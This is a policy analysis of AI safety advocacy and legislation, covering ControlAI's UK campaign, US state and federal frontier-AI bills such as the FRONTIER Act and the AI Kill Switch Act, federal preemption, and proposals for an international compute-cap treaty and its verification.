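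Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities responsible for protecting it. The definition makes no comparison with human ability, and it is closer to what advocates fear than a score on a set of tests would be. But a developer would have to predict what an unfinished system could do to the state, and a prosecutor would have to prove it, so in practice enforcement would depend mostly on the rules on precursors.

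The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the second reading for Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government backing, and it has not become law. If time for debate runs out on a Friday, one MP can usually block a private member's bill by calling out an objection.

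Writing the bill also gave opponents something to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile commentary on an American conservative site, presents ControlAI's role as a scandal and repeats a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London". Its evidence is a line from *Time* magazine, which reported that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. Outside groups routinely draft bills, and ControlAI had put its name on this one, so the accusation exposed little. A group that works in two countries should still expect to hear it, and the American sponsors should be ready to say who wrote which clauses.

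### How the Big Ask became law

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, Radiohead's singer. The campaign called for a law requiring the government to cut carbon emissions every year, and MPs from the three main parties had already put forward a bill to do this. No country had such a law. Climate change was already familiar, so the campaign could focus on the remedy.

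The campaign worked on MPs mainly through their constituents. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined an allied coalition. In the end, 412 MPs, 64% of the House, signed a motion in support. The House almost never debates such motions, and MPs can sign them with little effort or risk. But ministers could see that a majority of the Commons, including many MPs from their own party, publicly supported the bill.

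Competition between the parties then did much to persuade the government. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to change his party's image, took up the demand for a climate bill. Labour could no longer refuse without looking less green than the Conservatives. The government announced a bill in November 2006, 18 months after the launch, and brought in Bryony Worthington, who had worked on the campaign at Friends of the Earth, to help write it. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008 with almost no votes against.

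The Act sets limits for five-year periods, not the annual ones Friends of the Earth had wanted. Some climate legislation would probably have come in those years without the campaign, though it is hard to say how much. A major government review of the economics of climate change came out in October 2006, and Labour was already missing its own emissions target. The campaign most clearly influenced the form of the law, since binding national limits were its idea and one of its staff helped to draft them.

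ControlAI reached the same age, 18 months, in June 2026, the month NC12 lapsed. It had a fraction of the staff and no party leader competing for its approval. In response to one of its supporters' proposals, ministers had said they preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. The Big Ask suggests that finding a party leader who would gain from adopting the demand now matters more than collecting the next hundred signatures.

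### How to tell whether advocacy is working

Laws take years, so a campaign needs earlier signs of progress. The useful ones are actions that take effort or carry political risk for the legislator, such as putting a question to a minister, criticising the party's position in a speech, signing an amendment or voting against the whip. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, which led to 125 signatures, 11 supporters for an amendment and no recorded votes. Numbers fall like this in most campaigns. If meetings and signatures increase but amendment supporters and votes don't, the campaign is attracting legislators who agree with it but won't act.

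Campaigners should also ask what would have happened without their campaign, because several groups often try to persuade the same legislators. PauseAI UK (2026), for example, told a parliamentary committee that it had helped to organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter that more than 60 politicians signed. Some of those politicians may well be among ControlAI's 125, in which case donors who add up the two groups' results would count them twice.

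A lottery would give a much better answer. Suppose 400 MPs have never had a briefing. ControlAI could invite 200 of them, chosen at random, and leave the rest until the following year. If 10% of the uninvited MPs would take some public step on AI anyway, the formula for message tests, rearranged, gives the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect:

difference ≈ √(16 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

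The comparison has to include everyone invited, because those who accept are already more interested. If 40% accept, the briefing must raise the share of them who act by about 21 percentage points. That is a big effect, but not unrealistic for a method said to persuade half the people it reaches. MPs talk to each other, which would make the effect somewhat harder to measure. Daniel Bergan ran a trial of this kind in New Hampshire, where advocacy groups sent emails about a smoke-free workplaces bill to randomly chosen state legislators. He reported in 2009 that the emails made those legislators more likely to vote for it.

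Nobody can randomise a government's decision to change a bill. For single events, researchers use process tracing. They set out the chain of events that each explanation predicts and look for evidence that fits one better than the others. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. If officials wrote the October amendment before they had heard of NC12, for instance, NC12 didn't cause it. An internal memo proposing the amendment as a reply to Sobel would nearly prove the link. Most evidence falls in between and should change opinions only slightly.

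The public evidence that NC12 produced the October amendment is weak. The timing fits, but it fits other explanations equally well. The Hugging Face break-in was in July, and *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that legislators complained that month of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. The content fits less well, because the October text resembles a shutdown power far less than it resembles another amendment from the June debate, which would have sent data on AI-related incidents to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours. That June amendment mentions "autonomous or adaptive systems", and PauseAI UK had used almost the same words in its evidence in January, but this proves little because the government has described AI in those terms since 2023. ControlAI could strengthen its claim by asking the officials involved what prompted them,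 preferably through an interviewer who doesn't work for it.

Finally, a campaign should write down in advance which results would count as failure. Andrea Miotti (2026) came close in March, when he wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn British momentum into "concrete policy change". By December the government had rejected both the kill switch and the ban. Nobody had defined "concrete policy change", so it is unclear whether the October amendment counts and therefore whether ControlAI has failed its own test. A campaign could use thresholds like the illustrative ones below.

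| When | Good sign | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after signing | A quarter of signatories have asked a question, spoken or backed an amendment | Fewer than one in ten have |
| The next relevant bill | Supporters force a vote, and most signatories vote for the amendment | Supporters let it lapse, or most signatories stay away |
| After one year | A minister, committee chair or party leader adopts part of the demand | No one with power over the timetable has moved |
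| After two years | A binding duty is in law, and documents or officials link it to the campaign | Nothing binding has passed, or the link rests on timing alone |

Before it starts, the campaign should decide how it will respond to each kind of failure. If signatories won't act, it could stop recruiting new ones for six months and spend the time on those it has. If no minister has changed position after a year, it could shift money from briefings to reaching constituents in the seats ministers care about. Without such a rule, staff who have worked hard for the signatures will nearly always find a reason to collect more.

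## Getting from the full demand to laws that can pass

American legislators have had more success than ControlAI's supporters in Britain, but only with laws that do some of what a licensing regime would do. Supporters of licensing disagree about whether these laws bring licensing closer, and a campaign has to take a side whenever a weaker bill comes up for a vote.

A licensing office needs to know who the developers are, see their safety plans, learn of incidents, have their claims independently checked, and be able to stop a system. The table compares what states have enacted with what the FRONTIER Act would add. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and the details here come from its full text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

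| Power | State laws | FRONTIER Act | What a licence would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who the developers are | Registration in New York | Yearly disclosure statement from large developers | Power to refuse a registration |
| Seeing safety plans | Published plans in California, New York and Illinois | Federal minimum standards for the plans | Approval before training |
| Learning of incidents | Reports within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Reports within 72 hours nationwide | Little |
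| Independent checks | Outside audits in Illinois | Yearly audits, and six-monthly reviews of the biggest developers | A duty to act on the findings |
| Stopping a system | Nothing comparable | Emergency orders | Power to refuse without an emergency |

Registration looks most like a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement only covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting an accurate one. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI. To turn this clause into a licence, Congress would have to let officials refuse registration, specify the grounds and raise the fine.

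### What the states asked for and what they got

California's SB 1047 was close to licensing when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to certify to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, either that the model could not have certain hazardous capabilities or that precautions were in place. The attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and in August an Assembly committee removed the office and the perjury penalty and limited lawsuits filed before any harm occurred. The bill kept safety plans, audits, a shutdown capability and a duty not to release unreasonably dangerous models. Wiener had made these concessions to a company and a committee, but Governor Gavin Newsom could still veto the bill, and he did, partly because it singled out the most expensive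 models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in 2025 as a plan to protect whistleblowers and build a public computing cluster. He added requirements for safety plans, incident reports and, from 2030, outside audits after experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote, and Newsom, who had vetoed the bill's predecessor, signed it in September 2025. Large developers now have to publish a safety plan and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't stop them from releasing a model.

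To get New York's RAISE Act signed, its sponsors gave up its most important clause, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They had already given up outside audits by the time the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, whom the technology industry had lobbied heavily, signed it that December only after the sponsors accepted a text close to California's. The new text also cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new office in the state's financial regulator.

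Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, includes the outside audits that California and New York dropped. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts the audits will work. The law asks for auditors with "demonstrated competence" but doesn't expressly let any official write rules defining it. Developers also choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. He considers the audit clause well drafted and blames these weaknesses on the limited resources of a state government.

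Two California bills concern AI auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These proposals could make audits more trustworthy, but neither required frontier developers to hire an auditor, so another law would have to require audits.

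CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. These laws make it harder for companies to abandon good practices, but require little that the more careful companies weren't already doing.

Even a modest bill can fail if the White House objects. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by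 69.5% to 30.5%. The primary was about more than AI, but opposing the administration on this subject evidently didn't prevent him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Trahan and Obernolte's first proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI. Both parts would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight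 House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

The six-monthly reviews cover fewer developers after the split. The draft applied them to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires them only of "very large" developers, which have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years. "Large" developers, for which the thresholds are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over the same period, get a yearly audit of whether they follow their own plan. A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to fall into either category. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers would therefore have to report incidents and publish a report on each model it released, but would need neither a safety plan nor an audit.

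The reviewers would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. By that standard, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a lot of risk. Bullock also complained that the June draft didn't clearly require developers to act on a reviewer's findings. The July bill sets deadlines for the developer to reply in writing and for the reviewer to give an opinion of that reply, but still has no express penalty for rejecting the advice.

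The emergency power is the most important part of the bill for a licensing campaign. If the commerce secretary preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. After making a full written finding, the secretary can issue a 90-day final order and renew it with a new finding each time. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to ten years in prison.

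A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crimes or escape from control. This definition is broad, but the risk must also be "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Officials could therefore stop a model that seemed about to help someone release a pathogen, but they would struggle to stop a training run merely because nobody could predict what it would produce, which is the case where supporters most want a licence.

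Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day, 23 July. It would require developers to maintain the technical means to suspend or shut down their AI, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. Crowell & Moring says the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This power would generally be used later than the one in the FRONTIER Act, but a company can obey an order to stop only if it has the means to do so.

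The two bills would also conflict. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act makes the Act's own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another statute can authorise such a restriction only if it expressly mentions section 8(l). If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a developer could argue that the homeland security secretary's shutdown order was void. A campaign that supports both bills should ask for a cross-reference to section 8(l), which would fix this.

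### Do partial laws lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of partial laws think these laws create officials, evidence and allies that a stronger law will need. On the need for officials, Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and perhaps within two. Serious regulation would then fall to the federal government, because states lack the resources and constitutional authority. An agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he thinks Congress should start building one now. He accepts that the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has shown little interest in AI safety, but thinks legal powers are worth having in case the government's position changes.

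Critics reply that legislators have limited patience for any subject, and that once they have passed an "AI safety law", they can tell voters they dealt with the problem. Some experiments support this worry. David Hagmann and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were less willing to support a carbon tax after hearing about a painless way of encouraging households to use green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the painless measure would achieve. A campaign that backs an audit law should therefore say publicly, on the day the law passes, what it can't do.

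The sequence of American bills and laws offers some support for each side. Much of the federal text comes from state laws. Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated SB 53 almost word for word, and the FRONTIER Act's clause on yearly audits uses phrases from the Illinois law. SB 53's weaknesses also provided useful evidence. xAI complied with it by publishing a plan so general that it revealed little, and California couldn't demand a better one. The federal bill would let officials set minimum requirements for such plans. Several of SB 1047's lost provisions have also returned: the audits in Illinois, a dedicated office in New York, and the shutdown capability in the Kill Switch Act.

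Newsom's veto blocked the duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, Hochul's negotiations removed it from a second bill, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act contains it. So far, every successful law or serious federal bill helps officials find out what companies are doing, but none gives them a general power to stop them. The emergency orders would be the first real exception.

Events also explain much of the progress. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its unusual skill at hacking, had persuaded her to support the June draft. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. The state laws gave Congress more text to copy, but it might have acted without them. It probably wouldn't have acted in 2026 if there had been no frightening news.

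Political scientists call the effect of a law on later politics "policy feedback". Andrea Campbell's 2003 study of Social Security, the American public pension, is a well-known example. The programme gave older people money, free time and a common interest, and they became unusually active voters who defended it. Most AI safety laws create no such group, because people rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented. The FRONTIER Act would most clearly benefit the reviewers, who would earn fees and be largely protected from lawsuits. They would defend compulsory reviews, but they might resist a licensing office that wanted to do the reviews itself.

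Partial regulation can lead step by step to mandatory approval, or it can stay weak for decades, as American drug and chemical laws show. A 1906 law mainly let the government punish drug makers for false labels and adulterated medicines. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if officials didn't object in time. From 1962, officials had to approve new drugs before they could be sold. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing industrial chemicals on the market. A court overturned most of an asbestos ban in 1991, and Congress didn't fix the law until 2016.

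Both drug laws followed disasters, so the 1906 act alone doesn't explain them. But the act had put officials in place who knew its weaknesses and had drafted a replacement before the 1937 disaster. The chemicals regulator was in a worse position, because it often needed evidence of a risk before it could order the tests that would produce that evidence. A partial AI law is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it gives officials information without making them prove danger first. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly well, since its reporting duties apply to every covered developer.

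Even the successful example took 56 years to get from labeling rules to required approval. Advocates who expect superintelligence within a decade can't rely on progress that slow, so they have more reason to care whether a partial law blocks a faster route.

### Preemption

A partial federal law blocks stronger laws most directly when it preempts, or displaces, state laws on the same subject. The technology industry has sought preemption since at least 2025. After the Senate struck out a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, House leaders considered putting preemption into that year's defence bill (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states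 with "onerous" ones.

None of this changed a statute, but state legislators had reason to be nervous. Partial laws can be cut back as well as expanded. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, but in May 2026, with suits from xAI and the Justice Department pending, it replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

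Companies have a fair case for a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, points out that states can define the same AI product differently, and that small firms find it hardest to cope (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure depends on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Most of those 131 laws are irrelevant to frontier safety. Only three states have comparable frontier safety statutes, and complying with three similar laws can't be a large burden for a few very rich companies.

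The sponsors have now proposed three versions of preemption.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
| End date | Three years, unless Congress renews it | None | Not yet known |
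| Could a state license frontier developers? | No | Probably not | Probably |

The June version drew opposition from both parties. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the union federation AFL-CIO opposed it and that 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Lieu and the other chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock thought Congress should not pass the draft with a clause that broad. He would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with better federal rules on the same subjects.

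The July bill limits preemption to those three subjects, as that exchange would, but it defines auditing broadly. The definition includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model. The wording is tangled, but a court would probably read it as forbidding a state licence. The bill creates no federal licence, so states would give up the power to license and get nothing in return. The same clause protects developers too small for the federal duties, so a state couldn't make them publish a safety plan either.

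The bill also drops the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. Fiefia objected to that period on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and his objection applies with more force to preemption that never ends.

Timing is another problem. The bill doesn't delay preemption, but it would give large developers a year to publish their federal safety plans. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its own requirement that day, and the federal one might not apply until 1 March 2028. If officials took the full 180 days allowed for writing rules and then licensed the first reviewer immediately, the biggest developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal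 replacements are ready.

A state could argue that its existing law survives, because the bill preempts only "new substantive obligations". "New" might mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, or any that go beyond federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) undermines the first reading by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. Congress should say which meaning it intends instead of leaving this to a judge.

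Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By late November she had not published the full text, which will have to specify who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A state licence with a low threshold and weak tests, for example, might apply more widely than the federal rules but be less demanding.

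The difference between the two versions matters more after the November elections. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. Trump can veto a federal licensing law until 2029, so a state may be the only American government that could pass one before then. A state law would face lawsuits, and the state could hardly match federal expertise, but the law would give Congress a working text, as California's did for safety plans.

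### Voluntary promises

A president who opposes regulation can also point to promises that companies have already made. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It gives no official the right to see an audit, and a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

Promises like these can weaken the demand for law. In experiments on environmental policy published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that participants became less keen on strict government rules when they learned that firms had adopted modest voluntary programmes. The effect held for activists and government officials as well as ordinary voters, and it was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The accord's signatories include most of the leading American developers, so it comes close to that condition.

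Democrats have shown little sign of this effect so far. Trahan strengthened her bill seven weeks after the signing, and Amodei, whose company had signed, later proposed letting the government block unsafe models. Republicans who want a reason not to legislate may find the accord more useful. A campaign can answer them by asking each signatory to support a law that requires exactly what it promised, since a company that intends to keep its promise loses very little by agreeing.

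Anthropic's history shows why the law is needed. From 2023 its safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment, and its new policy said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but the public would most want the promise kept when companies are competing. A legal duty on every American developer would remove much of that excuse, though foreign rivals would remain.

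The existing partial laws wouldn't have preserved Anthropic's pledge to pause. California's law, already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, requires companies to follow their published safety plans but lets them rewrite those plans if they explain why. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would require a developer that significantly changes its plan to publish a justification within 30 days. A promise to pause would become binding only if federal officials made it part of the minimum requirements for every plan, and the bill doesn't clearly require them to. A campaign that can't win a licensing requirement should instead ask for a law that makes every safety plan state the results at which the company will stop, and makes the company get permission before weakening them.

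### Deciding whether to accept a compromise

A campaign can compare most partial bills by asking four questions.

1. Does it give officials a power they don't have?
2. Can officials or later legislators build on it without starting again?
3. Which parts expire, and when?
4. Does it forbid stronger rules?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced does very well on the first. It would give the federal government all five powers in the opening table, at least in limited form, including a lawful way to stop a model. It would also replace some of the improvisation of June 2026 with written findings, deadlines and a hearing.

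The result on the second question is mixed. A new under secretary could write and update rules for safety plans and reviewers, which is a good foundation for a licensing office. But that official could raise the bill's thresholds and not lower them, so as training gets more efficient, the law will miss models as capable as those it covered when it passed. The clause that makes emergency orders the only federal remedy is a smaller obstacle, because a later Congress can bypass it by naming the section.

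Nothing in the bill expires, which is good for the duties on developers but bad for preemption. The answer to the fourth question is yes, because of the wording about "approval". This matters for federal law too, because preemption is the main thing the industry wants from Congress. If companies get it permanently in exchange for audits, they will have much less reason to bargain over a proposed licence.

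A licensing campaign should therefore oppose the July text and say exactly which changes would end its opposition. Trahan's floor would be enough. If Republicans won't accept the floor, the campaign could settle for a bill that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin, deletes the words about approval, and ends preemption after three years while the duties continue. It should also ask for power to lower the thresholds but could accept the bill without that.

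The second package is worse for the states but may be more likely to pass. Trump wants a national standard, and a bill needs at least four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If he signed the package in March 2027, preemption would end in March 2030 under a different president, and companies would have to go back to Congress for more.

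## Campaigning for binding international limits

Even the best American licensing law would leave Chinese companies free to train whatever they liked. Advocates of binding international limits want to close that gap, but no legislature can do it alone. Congress can urge a president to negotiate, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, and pay for inspectors. Other governments still have to agree, and each fears stopping while a rival continues.

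A small calculation shows how much trust a government would need. Suppose its officials give a value of 10 to a world in which both they and their rival hold back, 2 to one in which both race, and 0 to holding back alone. Call the value of racing alone, and therefore winning, W. Holding back is the better choice if their confidence that the rival will do the same is above this level:

confidence needed = 2 ÷ (12 − W)

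If officials think the winner would probably lose control of its own AI, W might be 4, and 25% confidence in the rival is enough. If they think winning would be nearly as good as joint restraint, W might be 9, and they need 67%. If they think winning would be at least as good, W is 10 or more, and no amount of trust will persuade them. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two tasks that campaigners often confuse. Inspections can raise a government's confidence in its rival, but they won't sway a government that expects to win and to benefit from winning. Campaigners first need to persuade that government that winning is dangerous.

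The Trump administration is in that position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads its talks with China on AI, thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried in UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

### Three routes to an agreement

Most advocates want the United States and China to agree first, since nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, they would probably have a couple of years before another country caught up. A bilateral deal gives more time than a national law, but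 other countries eventually have to join. Its main weakness is that both governments must want it, and Western campaigners have hardly any influence in Beijing.

Other countries could write a treaty without them. On 22 September 2026, 20 governments, including those of Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly the same day that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In November, a French-led group that included Japan and the Netherlands promised to share early warnings of serious incidents, in a voluntary declaration that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed. A law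 professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* expects the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up.

A legislature could also pass a limit now that takes effect only when other countries match it. Congress might ban training above some threshold from the day the president certifies that China has an equivalent ban and that inspectors can check it. Opponents could not fairly call this unilateral disarmament. But a conditional law could easily never take effect. In the years before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the European Union offered to raise its target for cutting emissions from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it never judged that they had. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years after its adoption, it is still not in force because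 some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A conditional AI law should therefore name very few countries and say what counts as a match. It should also let someone other than the president decide whether the condition is met, so that one reluctant official cannot keep the law from taking effect.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would do

Campaigners have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a much more detailed text that sets three levels for the computation used to train a new model.

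| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The prohibition would start at a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, low enough to affect start-ups and some universities. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, but a separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to training them further.

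Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. This threshold makes sense because 16 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but five years to reach 10^24.

That margin would shrink if researchers kept finding more efficient training methods. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, in a little over four years a run at the bottom of the monitored range could match a run at today's ceiling. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

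To verify the limits on chips, governments would first have to find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Inspectors would then need physical access to the data centres to tell whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits, but these devices are still at an early stage.

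A council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members could presume, without proof, that a developer that broke the limits was trying to build superintelligence. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could move on to other means of disrupting the project. This wording is broad enough to cover sabotage and perhaps military force. States that refused to join could not buy AI chips, and members would promise at least not to obstruct reasonable measures against them.

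The authors acknowledge that America would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, governments could abuse their new powers, and the halt might last for decades. They also accept that no government is ready to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Campaigners can use the draft to show that someone has thought about enforcement, but they should be ready to defend the research ban, which will alarm many scientists who would support a limit on chips.

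### Would China refuse, or cheat?

No American government appears to have offered China a limit, so the claim that China would refuse one is untested. Beijing's public statements favour talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who also wants the United Nations to have the central role. In November Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news report in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither man proposed to stop training any AI systems. China's preference for the UN also fits poorly with MIRI's proposed two-member council, though China might like the near-veto it would have there.

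US export controls on chips are the main obstacle to a treaty at present. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. Four days later, the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, and that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. A treaty would need much the same tracking of chips, but so far Chinese officials have seen it used only to hold their companies back.

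The shortage of chips gives China some reason to bargain, since a joint halt would stop the leader too. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He said China was ordering few because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably several years behind. He has an interest in saying that export controls work. If he is right, the opportunity is temporary, because once China makes its own advanced chips, it will need an agreement less and outsiders won't easily be able to monitor its factories.

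Cheating is a harder objection to answer. A run of 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit, needs only about 800 H100s for a year. With cooling, they would draw about a megawatt, which could be hidden in the power use of any large factory. A bigger project is easier to see. Epoch AI put the training of xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Repeating that in a year would take some 40,000 H100s and more than 50 megawatts. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought around 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the middle figure is roughly right, there could already be enough untracked chips to train a frontier model when the treaty began.

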